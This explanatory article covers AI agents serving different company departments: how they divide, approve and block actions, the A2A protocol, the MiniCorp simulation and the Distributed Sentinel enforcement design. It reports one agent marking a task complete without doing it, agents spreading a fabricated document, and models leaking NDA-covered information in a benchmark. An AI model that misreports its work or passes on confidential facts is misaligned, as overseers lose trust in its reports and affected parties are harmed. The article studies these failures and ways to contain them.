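# AI systems in different departments that share information and can block each other's decisions

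## What departmental AI systems are and how they affect one another

A departmental AI system is an AI system that can propose or take actions on behalf of one unit of an organisation. A unit is a department or team with its own task, data and responsibilities, such as purchasing, finance, legal, human resources or the warehouse. A purchasing system might compare suppliers' prices and draft orders, while a finance system in the same company forecasts cash and releases payments. The two may run on the same language model but behave differently because each has its own documents, instructions and software tools. One system's actions can also affect the other's area. For example, even an order that the purchasing department considers cheap reduces the company's bank balance.

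Most departmental systems are agents, which are language models with a role, tools and the ability to act over several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Software around the model turns its text into actions, such as a database query or an email, and feeds the outcome back in as new text. The same software can include an approval checkpoint, which halts the loop until a person or another system gives approval. A program that drafts one reply to one prompt has no such loop, so it is not an agent. Reid and colleagues note that words like "plans" are shorthand for a pattern of output and do not imply human-like understanding.

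### Which arrangements count

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the rules that bind every agent in them. Under what they call singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents, sets their permissions and can change any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and accept common rules. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents on the internet, with no central authority. Departmental systems fall under singular governance, so the organisation that runs them can impose controls on all of them. A retailer, for example, can require its purchasing and finance systems to exchange cash requests on a fixed form, but it needs a supplier's consent to require the same of the supplier's system.

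Buying the software from a vendor does not change this, since Reid and colleagues treat the organisation and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent. But an organisation can easily cross the boundary without noticing. For example, if the supplier starts using its own agent to answer the purchasing system's emails, the retailer's arrangement includes an agent that the retailer does not govern.

Departmental systems differ from a single assistant that calls helpers. Commercial coding assistants, for instance, start several worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. The assistant acts as an orchestrator, meaning a program or agent that assigns work to other agents and collects their results. Its workers serve one objective, whereas departmental systems have standing tasks, such as managing a cash balance or legal risk, that can conflict. Placing an orchestrator above departmental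 systems is still one of several ways a company can coordinate them.

Systems can affect one another without exchanging messages. For Reid and colleagues, a link is any channel through which one agent changes what another does or knows, including a file that both read and write. When a purchasing system commits cash on Monday, a finance system's forecast on Tuesday starts from a lower balance, even if no one designed the two to work together. TechTarget's trade-press commentary *Enterprise AI is becoming a coordination problem* adds that systems a company installs separately may automate the same process or produce conflicting results, but it gives no figures on how often that happens.

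### Proposing, approving and executing

An action passes through three steps: proposal, approval and execution. Proposing means putting forward a specific action with its details (supplier, amount, date), which changes nothing outside the system. Approving means deciding, with the authority to do so, that the action may go ahead. Executing means carrying it out, so that money moves or a contract binds, and this is often hard to reverse. One system could take all three steps, but human organisations have long kept them separate. Reid and colleagues recommend doing the same with agents, so that no single actor can both initiate and approve a consequential action.

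A reviewer is a system that judges another system's proposal. Its objections are only advice unless it also holds a veto, as some reviewers do. A reviewer with a veto can stop a proposed action, whatever the other systems conclude, until somebody changes the action or overrides the veto.

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of specialised agents in company workflows, shows how software can enforce the separation. The first layer controls which tools each agent has. A human resources agent gets human resources tools, all operational agents get email, calendar, chat and file storage, and agents with an approval role can only read documents in a local workspace. The second layer checks identity. Each agent holds its own token for each service, and the server rejects any call without a valid one, even if the agent constructed the call by accident. Together, these layers prevent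 an approving agent from carrying out what it approves.

The facts, documents and rules that one system can see form its local context. Local contexts differ partly because of confidentiality (few companies would open salary files to a system that writes to suppliers) and partly because most of what one unit holds is useless to another. Goals differ because each unit is responsible for a different result. A system's permissions follow from its local context and goals. Researchers build the same divisions into their test environments. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) models a company with 17 agents across seven domains, including engineering, finance, legal and security. Many units have their own channels to the outside world, and the model includes ten outside destinations for data, from a supplier portal to a press-release wire.

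### A retailer's order

In an invented example used throughout, a retailer's purchasing system proposes a 480,000-euro order. The supplier requires 30 percent, or 144,000 euros, in advance. The expected profit is 36,000 euros, or 7.5 percent of the order. Each department has a fact relevant to the decision.

| Unit | Local context | How the order could turn out badly |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Prices, sales forecasts, the supplier's terms | The goods sell for less than forecast |
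| Finance | The cash position | The prepayment leaves too little for other bills |
| Legal | An open inquiry into the supplier | The supplier fails to deliver and keeps the prepayment |
| Warehouse | Its free space | The goods arrive and there is nowhere to put them |

Suppose first that purchasing acts alone. Everything in its local context favours the order. To see what the missing legal fact is worth, assume that the retailer earns the 36,000 euros if the supplier delivers and loses the whole prepayment if it does not. With *p* as the chance of non-delivery, the average result in euros is

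(1 − *p*) × 36,000 − *p* × 144,000 = 36,000 − 180,000*p*.

The order breaks even at *p* = 0.2. A purchasing system that assumes a 2 percent risk, which is reasonable for an ordinary supplier, calculates a gain of 32,400 euros. If the inquiry makes 25 percent a better estimate, the same formula gives a loss of 9,000 euros. Both percentages are illustrative. A more capable model in purchasing would not do better, because the information that changes the result is in legal's files. Cash is a different kind of problem, because an order can be profitable on average and still leave the company unable to pay wages in the week the prepayment is due.

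Agents may also fill such gaps by assuming the usual case. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that receives a request for a flight to Sydney with no departure airport or cabin class. The agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it buys a business-class fare from the wrong airport for a short-term contractor.

If every system had access to everything, the purchasing system would see the inquiry and could reveal it to the supplier in a careless email. According to Reid and colleagues, this risk arises because developers train language models to deal with one user at a time, and the models cannot reliably use information while withholding it from some of the parties they deal with. Models can also forget important material or drift from their task as the amount of text they are given grows, and payroll records and floor plans would add a great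 deal of text to a decision that depends on a few facts. Purchasing needs to know only that, for now, the company should not pay this supplier in advance, and it does not need the legal file for that.

The remaining extreme is to let every system block every action. The order then goes through only if finance, legal, the warehouse and every other unit with a system agree. This reduces missed errors, in which reviewers let a harmful or wrong action through, but increases wrongful blocks, in which a reviewer stops a sound one. The units have little reason to notice wrongful blocks. The legal department answers for legal trouble but loses nothing when the company forgoes 36,000 euros of profit, so a system instructed to minimise legal risk will lean towards refusal. If a system refuses without explanation, purchasing also can't see how easily it might meet the objection. The warehouse may only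 need the goods in two deliveries, and finance may only need a smaller prepayment. The company therefore needs rules about which unit may block what, and on which grounds.

### Why organisations divide work and knowledge

Companies faced the same choice long before they had software to make it. James March and Herbert Simon argued in 1958 that human decision-makers have bounded rationality. According to the summary in *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026), limits on attention, memory and computing capacity prevent any individual from processing all the relevant information or weighing every alternative. Organisations respond by splitting a problem into manageable parts, sending information to whoever decides each part, and coordinating the results. A related idea is satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. The academic blog post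 *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) places this idea at the centre of Simon's work. For example, a purchasing department that satisfices looks for an acceptable order within its budget and leaves the payroll to others.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) explains when such a division works. Simon imagined a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. After a few hours, the cubicles in each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, temperatures have evened out across the building. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if each part behaves almost independently in the short run and depends only on the aggregate behavior of the other parts in the long run. He compared departmental boundaries to the walls between rooms, because two employees of the same department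 generally interact more than two employees of different departments.

The same paper contains a parable about the benefit of finished parts. Two watchmakers assemble watches of about 1,000 pieces, and each faces a 1 percent chance of interruption at every piece. One must start over whenever he is interrupted, while the other builds stable sub-assemblies of ten pieces and loses only the one he is working on. Simon estimates that the first takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Similarly, a department's finished work, such as a list of vetted suppliers, remains usable if an order falls through.

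Near decomposability describes how strongly departments usually interact, however, and the retailer's order is unusual. The buying department can ignore what legal knows without harm for hundreds of routine purchases, but a fact that legal knows decides this one. The idea is also harder to apply when agents act quickly. A purchasing agent may place many orders before the department heads next meet, so effects that used to reach other departments slowly can arrive within the hour.

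*Organization Design* (Galbraith, 1974) builds on Simon's account of cognitive limits to explain when units need more contact. It ties an organisation's form to the uncertainty of its tasks. Routine work can run through a hierarchy with limited information channels. Uncertain work that depends on several units needs more capacity, which an organisation can obtain through direct relations between units, better information systems or slack, meaning spare resources that make coordination less urgent. A repeat order for shelf labels needs only a spending limit. The 480,000 euro order needs contact between purchasing and legal, and a large cash reserve would provide slack by making finance's view less pressing.

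Waites applies the theory to AI by comparing the limited text a model can process at once to a person's limited attention. He adds that AI has an advantage, because an agent without access to a file cannot open it, whereas an employee can ignore a rule against doing so. Reid and colleagues list several limits to the comparison. Many agents may be copies of one specification and so repeat the same flaw everywhere, they are not deterred by the threat of dismissal, and their failures can spread faster than a person can step in. Theories of human organisations give good reasons for dividing knowledge between systems, but they assume that members differ in their judgement, which may not be true in a company running one model in every department.

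### How far companies have deployed such systems

Individual agents are common in large companies, but deliberately connected departmental systems are rare. The most direct evidence comes from Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups up to mid-2026. They found that companies had several agents but seldom designed them to coordinate, and they had yet to see an organisation connect agents across multiple business functions through explicit protocols. Their acknowledgements name ten people consulted on industry practice, so the finding is informed testimony rather than a census. Products for this purpose do exist. Reid and colleagues cite an orchestrator from the software company ServiceNow that coordinates specialised agents across departments.

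Official statistics are more representative but cover all kinds of AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on the same survey, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer functions. A Federal Reserve (2026) comparison lists the Census figure of 18 percent alongside 78 percent from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey, which weights its answers by employment. Weighting cannot explain the whole gap, since it raises the Census figure only to 32 percent, so any single adoption rate calls for caution.

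*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with more than a billion dollars in revenue, 40 percent said that they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* breaks the results down by function, from 12 percent in IT, 11 percent in knowledge management and 10 percent in software engineering down to 3 percent in manufacturing. At most 12 percent of respondents can therefore have agents at scale in both of any two given departments.

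Two other surveys found low rates of coordination among agents. Inc. Russia reports that about 15 percent of 501 leaders in a Deloitte survey described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents. *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, an article in the trade outlet Sostav, covers a study of more than 1,300 leaders by Tata Consultancy Services, an IT-services vendor. Nine percent said their companies used agents that can safely coordinate workflows between business applications, and 44 percent said that important information stays inside departments or is scattered across documents. Both coordination figures are higher than the near-zero rate that Reid and colleagues observed, perhaps because "coordinated" can describe a chain of agents within customer support as well as a link between purchasing and legal.

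Some figures on agent adoption come from vendors and should be treated separately. Salesforce, which sells agents, surveyed 1,050 IT decision-makers with Deloitte. Techzine's *Everyone works with AI agents, but who controls the agents?* reports that respondents put the average at 12 agents per large organisation, with a forecast rise to 20 by 2027. Databricks, a data-platform company, announced 327 percent growth in multi-agent workflows on its own platform. Techzine's *Multi-agent systems set to dominate IT environments in 2026* repeats that figure without a starting number, so the rise could be from 100 workflows to 427 or from 100,000 to 427,000. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, reports that early adopters Adobe, Freeport-McMoRan, Kyndryl and Salesforce itself have moved towards fewer, more targeted agent deployments and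 are seeing benefits from them.

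## How the systems divide and coordinate work

A company that connects its departmental systems has to decide what each system can request from the others and where to keep the plan they follow. It can put an orchestrator in charge, let the systems send messages to one another, or give them a shared workspace. Many companies will combine these approaches, but the retailer's 480,000-euro order faces different problems under each.

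### An orchestrator that assigns tasks

Purchasing submits the order to the orchestrator, which divides the decision into checks for the other systems. Finance checks whether the company can pay 144,000 euros on the supplier's date, legal checks whether prepaying this supplier is safe, and the warehouse checks whether it has room. Suppose legal raises no objection, but the warehouse has space for only half the goods until the end of the month. The orchestrator asks purchasing to arrange two deliveries, then repeats only the checks affected by the change. If the payment dates change, finance must repeat its check, but legal does not need to.

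The orchestrator's record is the current plan, so anyone can check the state of the order in one place. But the replies in it can go out of date. If finance answers on Monday, another department pays a large invoice on Tuesday and legal answers on Wednesday, the orchestrator combines a current legal opinion with an outdated bank balance. It can avoid this by timestamping each reply and asking finance again just before carrying out the order.

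An outage of the orchestrator stops every order, including those that purchasing and finance could settle between themselves. A wrong plan can do more damage than an outage because the work continues. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a pipeline in which one agent planned, a second executed and a third criticised. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. If the retailer's orchestrator leaves legal off its list, the company can prepay a supplier under inquiry even if finance and the warehouse do their checks perfectly.

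### Direct messages between peers

Without an orchestrator, purchasing writes to the other three systems itself. Finance replies that it can spare 96,000 euros in advance but not 144,000. Purchasing negotiates, and the supplier accepts the smaller prepayment if it can deliver everything at once. But the warehouse has already reserved space for two deliveries, and it will keep to that plan until purchasing tells it about the change.

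Each system assembles its own version of the plan from the messages it happens to receive, and none holds the whole plan. A version number on the order helps, as does a rule that an approval counts only for the version it names. The number of possible conversations also grows quickly, because *n* systems form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 pairs for four systems and 136 for seventeen.

The advantage is that no central component can fail and stop all work. If legal's system fails, orders that do not need legal can proceed. But a stalled order may go unnoticed because nobody is assigned to watch it, and an investigator must later reconstruct what happened from several systems' records. Misunderstandings are also common. Reid and colleagues cite an empirical study in which miscoordination between agents accounted for roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems. Some agents withheld information,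 some failed to ask for clarification, and some acted inconsistently with the reasoning they had given.

Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. For the retailer's order, the form might require a supplier, an amount, a prepayment, a payment date and a version number. Software can reject a form with an empty field before anyone acts on a guess, but it cannot check whether a completed field is correct.

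### A shared workspace

The systems can also coordinate through a record that they all read and write. Purchasing enters the supplier, price and dates, finance marks the cash as reserved, legal enters the supplier's status, and the warehouse books a slot. The record holds the plan, and no system has to know which others will need its entry. Companies can end up with this arrangement by accident. Reid and colleagues found that agents working for different employees already interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

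When two systems read the same record at nearly the same time, one may act on outdated information. Suppose the company has 200,000 euros to spare. The purchasing system reads that figure and commits 144,000 euros, while the marketing system reads it and commits 100,000 euros to a campaign. Each read the correct balance, but together they have committed 244,000 euros. Databases commonly prevent this by accepting a change only if the record is the same as when the system making the change read it. The database then rejects marketing's entry, and the marketing system has to start again from a balance of 56,000 euros.

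If the workspace goes down, all the systems stop. A false entry can be harder to deal with, because the other systems build on it. Reid and colleagues describe how one agent's fabricated document can enter a shared environment, where a second agent treats it as real and the others adapt until it looks like established fact. They suggest marking verified entries and periodically checking the record against an outside source. The retailer can also let only the legal system edit the supplier's legal status, so that a careless summary by purchasing cannot change "inquiry open" to "cleared".

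### What agent protocols standardise

A company can design its own forms for these exchanges, but products from different vendors need a common format. Google published an open one, the Agent2Agent (A2A) standard, in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The March 2026 version standardises four things (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). An agent card states what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a status, a message carries text or data, and an artifact is what the task produces.

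Suppose purchasing's agent reads the card of legal's agent and sends it a message asking it to check the supplier. Legal's agent opens a task, whose status goes from submitted to working. If the supplier's registration number is missing, the status changes to "input required" until purchasing provides it. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A completed check might produce an artifact with one line of advice. Purchasing's agent has no view of legal's files, tools or internal plans, because A2A is designed to treat the agent at the other end as opaque.

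The protocol's default suits short tasks better than long ones. Ghumare notes that the sender's call does not return until the task ends or needs input, unless the sender asks for an immediate return. For a legal check that takes two days, purchasing would therefore need to ask for an immediate return and track the task's status separately.

A standard format does not settle who may decide, a gap that AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes in detail. A2A requires each agent to check whether a caller has access, but lets whoever builds the agent set the limits of that access. A task can pause with the status "authorisation required", and the request can pass up a chain of agents until it reaches a person. A2A does not define what that person's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Under A2A's current draft, an agent must not assume that an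 approval covers later messages on the same task unless its own software, the issuer of the approval or an extension specifies that it does. A retailer that wants one approval to cover two instalments of a prepayment therefore needs a rule that allows it.

An A2A message also has no field for the operation that the sender wants. Finance's agent must work out from the text whether purchasing is asking for a cash forecast or a payment, so the software has no operation name to compare with a rule such as "purchasing may not release payments". AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow the sender's existing permissions, since otherwise an agent could gain authority by claiming it. AGNTCY has an interest in describing this gap because it develops identity software for agents, but O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?* also finds that the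 protocols lack a mature common way to handle delegated authority when one agent passes part of its task to a second, which starts a third.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that each agent, or its actions, be linked to a person or company through an authenticated identity. They expect shared infrastructure to be easier to adopt within one organisation than between several, where the parties may choose incompatible protocols. Identity helps establish who answers for an action, but an agent verified as belonging to purchasing may still request something outside that department's authority. The retailer therefore has to keep its own list of which system may propose, approve and execute each kind of action.

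### MiniCorp

*MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online retailer in which agents running on the model GPT-5.6 Sol hold standing roles, including a chief executive, a quality engineer and leads for supply, demand and finance. The researchers define each role by a list of the business data it is responsible for and the types of decision it may propose, and this list shapes most of the work. They give the role no procedure, deadline or rule for when to escalate. There is no central scheduler, so the agents email and chat with one another and each manages its own queue.

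The agents can propose only actions from a fixed catalogue, such as setting a price, placing a purchase order or choosing a supplier, because the simulator cannot execute free text. The chief executive accepts or rejects each proposal. Accepted decisions take effect at the start of the next simulated week, so the agents cannot see a result and then rewrite the decision that caused it. MiniCorp combines peer messages with a shared record and central approval. The roles have different authority, but all of them can read the same business data, so a problem like the retailer's, in which only legal knows about the inquiry, cannot arise in the experiment.

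The value of the results depends partly on the simulated market, which includes customers' searches, advertising auctions and rival sellers. When Zeng and colleagues changed prices by 10 percent, sales moved about three percent in the opposite direction for each one percent change in price, close to published estimates. When a product was out of stock for two weeks, 59 percent of the lost sales came after it was available again, because weak recent sales had lowered its search ranking. Slow coordination between roles can therefore cost money long after someone fixes the original problem. Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested whether these patterns hold in independently generated markets.

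The records contain 30,248 items of work. Agents carried 58 percent of them over from the previous week, and another 31 percent came from colleagues' messages or urgent interruptions. Only 11 percent came from an agent's own plan for the week. The chief executive rejected 29 percent of proposed decisions in replenishment and logistics and 25 percent in advertising and pricing, compared with 13 percent in quality incidents. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the chief executive examined proposals to spend money more closely, although its instructions did not tell it to. The rejection rates could also differ because the spending proposals were worse.

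To test how the company reacts to trouble, the researchers created ten situations and ran each twice for eight weeks. A run succeeded if an agent proposed the expected action and the chief executive accepted it. Eleven of the 20 runs succeeded, and in four others the company did part of what was necessary.

| Situation | Successful runs | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine and false damage claims | 2 of 2 | Refunded the genuine claims only |
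| Listings switched off despite available stock | 2 of 2 | Switched all six back on in week 1 |
| Seasonal dip in demand | 2 of 2 | Left prices and advertising budgets alone |
| Shortage of a part used in many products | 1 of 2 | Aimed purchase orders at the affected products |
| Advertising for sold-out products | 1 of 2 | Paused all 15 listings in one run and none in the other |
| Product with a cheap specification | 1 of 2 | Switched the component in one run |
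| Rivals driving up advertising costs | 1 of 2 | Defended the budget in one run and cut it in the other |
| Collapsed customer ratings | 1 of 2 | Held the budget and worked on quality |
| Supplier of defective goods | 0 of 2 | Audited the supplier and held stock, but kept the supplier |
| Four urgent problems at once | 0 of 2 | Worked on the loudest problem instead of the one that was compounding |

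Some of these scores need careful interpretation. The right response to the seasonal dip was to do nothing, and the agents did nothing because they were deadlocked. For the defective supplier, Zeng and colleagues list holding stock and auditing among the available responses, but they count both runs as failures because the agents never replaced the supplier.

The agents exchanged 15,970 messages in these tests, or about 100 per simulated week. Zeng and colleagues read the records to see whether the messages mattered, and they judged another agent's contribution irreplaceable in four situations. The company succeeded in five of the eight runs of those situations and in six of the other twelve runs, a difference too small to support a conclusion. The study also had no run in which a single agent held every power, so it cannot show whether dividing the company into roles helped.

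### When one role sees a problem and another can fix it

In MiniCorp, the quality engineer can diagnose a defect, but only supply chain can put the affected stock on hold. The two roles therefore wrote to each other often, with 704 exchanges from quality to supply chain and 595 in the other direction, more than any other pair that did not include the chief executive.

The split caused no trouble when six listings were off despite available stock. The supply lead spotted them in the first week but wasn't authorized to switch them on, so it wrote to the demand lead. The demand lead was authorized to do so and already had the same data, but its plan for the week focused on other work, so the message drew its attention to the listings.

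The supply lead made a similar request when it found 19 live listings with no stock and asked the demand lead to pause them. The demand lead sent detailed replies full of data that never addressed the request, then marked the task as complete without pausing any of the listings. Zeng and colleagues call this behaviour evasive, but an agent that had lost track of the request could have left the same record.

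A protocol with task statuses, such as A2A, would not have caught the failure, because the agent doing the work would still be the one to report that it had finished. The company could instead let the requester close the task, or have software check that the listings are offline. It could also let the supply lead pause a listing, but only when its stock is zero. The supply lead would then not have to wait for a colleague, but would take over part of the demand lead's authority without being responsible for sales.

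Coordination was simpler when the role that found an opportunity could also act on it. The listing lead noticed that certain search phrases led to more purchases and added them to a charger's title. Weekly sales rose from 91 to 189 units at the same price, although Zeng and colleagues don't report testing the old title in parallel.

### Central or local decisions

Companies with human managers have long disagreed about how much authority to centralise. The business historian Alfred Chandler held that coordination needs a managerial hierarchy, but at General Motors, Alfred Sloan left authority with the division managers and set up committees where they exchanged information. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) modelled this disagreement mathematically in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*

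The model has two divisions with one decision each. In the retailer's case, purchasing could choose the size of an order, *d*₁, and the warehouse the space to reserve, *d*₂, both in pallets above or below the normal amount. Purchasing's sales forecast favours the amount *θ*₁, and the warehouse's conditions favour *θ*₂. Each manager knows only their own figure. Leaving out a constant, purchasing's profit is

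*π*₁ = −(*d*₁ − *θ*₁)² − *δ*(*d*₁ − *d*₂)².

The first term is the loss when an order does not suit local conditions, and the second is the loss when it does not fit the space. *δ* sets how much the second loss matters relative to the first. The warehouse's profit has the same form. Each manager gives a weight of *λ*, between one half and one, to their own division's profit and 1 − *λ* to the other's, while headquarters weighs both equally.

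Managers in this model gain from exaggerating. If purchasing's forecast calls for 100 extra pallets, headquarters will settle on fewer so that the order fits the warehouse's plans. That compromise goes further than purchasing would like, so purchasing would benefit if headquarters believed that the forecast was higher. Alonso and colleagues calculate the most profitable overstatement for a manager whose listener would believe anything. As a share of the true figure, it is

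(2*λ* − 1)*δ* / (*λ* + *δ*) towards headquarters, and

(2*λ* − 1)(*λ* + *δ*) / (*λ*(1 − *λ*) + *δ*) towards the other division.

With *λ* = 0.6 and a true figure of 100 pallets, the formulas give these claims:

| Importance of fit (*δ*) | Best claim to headquarters | Best claim to the other division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 109 | 130 |
| 5 | 118 | 121 |
| 50 | 120 | 120 |

Real listeners know about the temptation and discount what they hear, so managers can convey only a rough range, such as "a large order". The company loses information even though nobody is fooled. The ranges get rougher as the temptation grows.

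Alonso and colleagues prove that, for two similar divisions, local decisions are better than central ones whenever the managers' incentives are sufficiently aligned, even if coordination is extremely important. The table helps explain this result, which surprised people who expected close coordination to require a central decision. As fit becomes more important, headquarters pays less attention to local conditions, and managers exaggerate more to compensate. Messages between divisions improve, because each manager wants to avoid a mismatch and takes more notice of the other. Managers still tell headquarters more than they tell each other, but the difference shrinks towards zero. When decisions are local, each manager also has exact knowledge of their own division's conditions.

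The proof depends on managers favouring their own divisions, and a company that writes its systems' objectives may be able to remove that bias. It could tell purchasing to count the warehouse's costs in full, which sets *λ* to one half. Both formulas then give zero, and Alonso and colleagues note that all the structures they compare would perform equally well. Although a purchasing system does not need a bonus, they argue that human companies seldom go this far because managers also need a reason to put effort into their own divisions.

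MiniCorp offers some evidence that shared instructions can change what several roles do together. In one run, the researchers told the chief executive, advertising lead and finance lead to accept short-term advertising losses for the sake of later sales. A second run began from the same starting point without this guidance. Over 26 weeks, the guided company spent about 1,700 dollars on advertising and had 1,913 dollars of gross profit left after paying for it. The unguided company spent about 50 dollars and lost 7 dollars by the same measure. The comparison rests on a single pair of runs and concerns patience more than favouritism between departments.

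Written objectives do not guarantee the intended behaviour, though. Reid and colleagues treat an agent's misinterpretation of its instructions as a separate risk. The people who write the instructions can also reintroduce the old bias. A head of purchasing whose bonus depends on the department's results still has an incentive to configure a system that requests too much.

Alonso and colleagues also assume that nobody can verify a manager's claim. But a company can often check a departmental system's claim against the data behind it, within the limits of confidentiality. If the orchestrator can open the forecast, the purchasing system cannot easily claim 130 pallets when the forecast shows 100. Claims that rest on judgement, such as how a new product will sell, are harder to check.

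The model also assumes that headquarters cannot commit in advance to how it will use the information it receives. Software makes such commitments easier. A retailer can program a rule that splits any order larger than the free space, and apply it whatever purchasing says next. Alonso and colleagues point out that central decisions are always at least as good as local ones in theories where organisations can fully commit in this way. This weakens the incentive-based case for letting AI systems decide locally.

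Moving and processing information still takes time and resources. Economists study this problem in team theory, which follows Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's 1972 work and assumes that everyone shares the organisation's goals. An orchestrator that must read every sales forecast and floor plan can overlook the relevant line or answer too late, even if no system has exaggerated anything. The retailer might therefore leave routine order sizes to purchasing and the warehouse, and centralise decisions about the cash balance, which every department draws on.

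MiniCorp does not show how much incentives matter for departmental AI systems, because its roles all read the same data. Researchers could test this directly by giving a purchasing agent a forecast that the other agents cannot see, varying how strongly its instructions favour its own department, and comparing the forecast with what the agent reports to an orchestrator and to a peer.

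## Sharing restrictions without sharing confidential data

Legal could warn purchasing about the supplier in an ordinary message without sending its file, but the next agent can easily drop the warning when it summarises the message. Several recent designs instead attach the restriction to the information as a machine-readable label, which software checks whenever an agent tries to act. The design closest to departmental systems dates from April 2026, and its designers ran all the tests of it described here.

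### Violations that no department can detect alone

Jie Wu and Ming Gong, of the software company Atlassian, presented this design in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, the paper with the model company of 17 agents. They wanted to prevent context-fragmented violations, in which systems break an organisation's rules without recognising it. Each step looks permitted to the system taking it because another unit holds the relevant fact.

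In the paper's main example, a research agent tells a marketing agent: "Fixed concurrency bug in Titan authentication module." A non-disclosure agreement covers Project Titan. The research department has a record of the agreement, but marketing does not, and the marketing agent mentions the fix in an email to customers. Research is allowed to tell colleagues about bug fixes, and marketing is allowed to tell customers about improvements, but the two steps together break the agreement.

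To state this formally, suppose that departmental systems take the actions *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ in turn. Let *L*ₜ be the local context of the system that takes action *a*ₜ, and let *F* be all the facts that the departments hold between them. The sequence is a context-fragmented violation if

every *a*ₜ is permissible given *L*ₜ, but *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ together are impermissible given *F*.

A check that uses only marketing's local context cannot reliably prevent this leak, however capable its model is. Suppose marketing has exactly the same information at a second company, but Titan is already public there and the email is harmless. The check gets the same input in both companies, so it blocks the email with the same probability *q*. It therefore misses the leak in the first company with probability 1 − *q* and blocks the harmless email in the second with probability *q*, so the two error rates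 always add up to 1. A check that stops 90 percent of such leaks also stops 90 percent of the harmless emails that look the same to it.

The research department cannot solve the problem alone either, because its agent sends the message without information about whether marketing will use the news in a customer email or the staff newsletter. This gap is unplanned, whereas some arrangements withhold sources from a reviewer on purpose.

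The argument covers only cases that look identical from inside a department. Confidential projects often have code names or other telltale signs, so a cautious model can guess better than chance, but research could supply the fact it is guessing at.

Confidential information is harder to detect after an agent rewrites it. The marketing agent might turn the message into "Signing in to our next product will be more reliable," which still tells customers that an unannounced product exists. A filter that searches for "Titan" or "confidential" would miss this, and the access rules on research's files do not apply to a new sentence in marketing's draft.

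### How Distributed Sentinel decides

The design, called Distributed Sentinel, places a small program known as a sidecar beside each department's agent. All of the agent's messages and tool calls pass through it. In the Titan example, the process has five steps:

1. The research agent writes its message. Its sidecar uses a language model to match the text to Titan's entry in research's records. It then attaches a provenance label, a machine-readable tag that travels with information and records where it came from and what recipients may do with it. This label holds the entry's identifier, the tag "NDA", a ban on external audiences and a digital signature.
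2. The marketing agent drafts its email and tries to send it. Marketing's sidecar intercepts the call before anything leaves the company.
3. The sidecar copies marketing's own records, applies the proposed action to the copy and checks marketing's rules against the result. The real records stay unchanged in the meantime.
4. For every label that came with the information, the sidecar sends a yes-or-no query to the department that issued it. Research's sidecar receives the question whether information about Titan may go to an external audience, and it answers no.
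5. A single "no" blocks the email. The sidecar logs the decision, and the marketing agent learns only that it cannot send the email.

The signature prevents other agents from loosening a restriction along the way, because issuing a valid label for research requires research's private key. The query also lets research make the final decision at the moment of sending. If the agreement has ended since the message went out, research can answer yes.

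The whole check takes about 106 milliseconds, including 90 to match text to records and about 6 to query the other department. An agent typically needs 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to write a response, so the delay is small by comparison. However, the designers measured it on a single graphics processor, and departments in different data centres would probably wait longer for answers.

### Violations with and without enforcement

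The designers built a benchmark of 200 scenarios, with 160 violations in nine categories and 40 legitimate cases. They gave each agent only its own department's policies and a prompt urging it to carry out the task. Without enforcement, eight models committed between 14 and 98 percent of the possible violations.

| Model | Violations without enforcement | With Distributed Sentinel | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
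| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.8% | 5.6% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2% | 5.0% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 3.8% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.6% | 3.1% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | 6.2% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 5.0% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 88.1% | 4.4% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.5% | 5.0% | 95% |

GPT-5.4 committed twice as many violations as the older GPT-4.1, so a newer model is not necessarily safer here. The designers think the differences reflect how cautious each vendor trained its models to be. They do not report how many of the 40 legitimate tasks each model refused, which matters because a model that refused everything would commit no violations.

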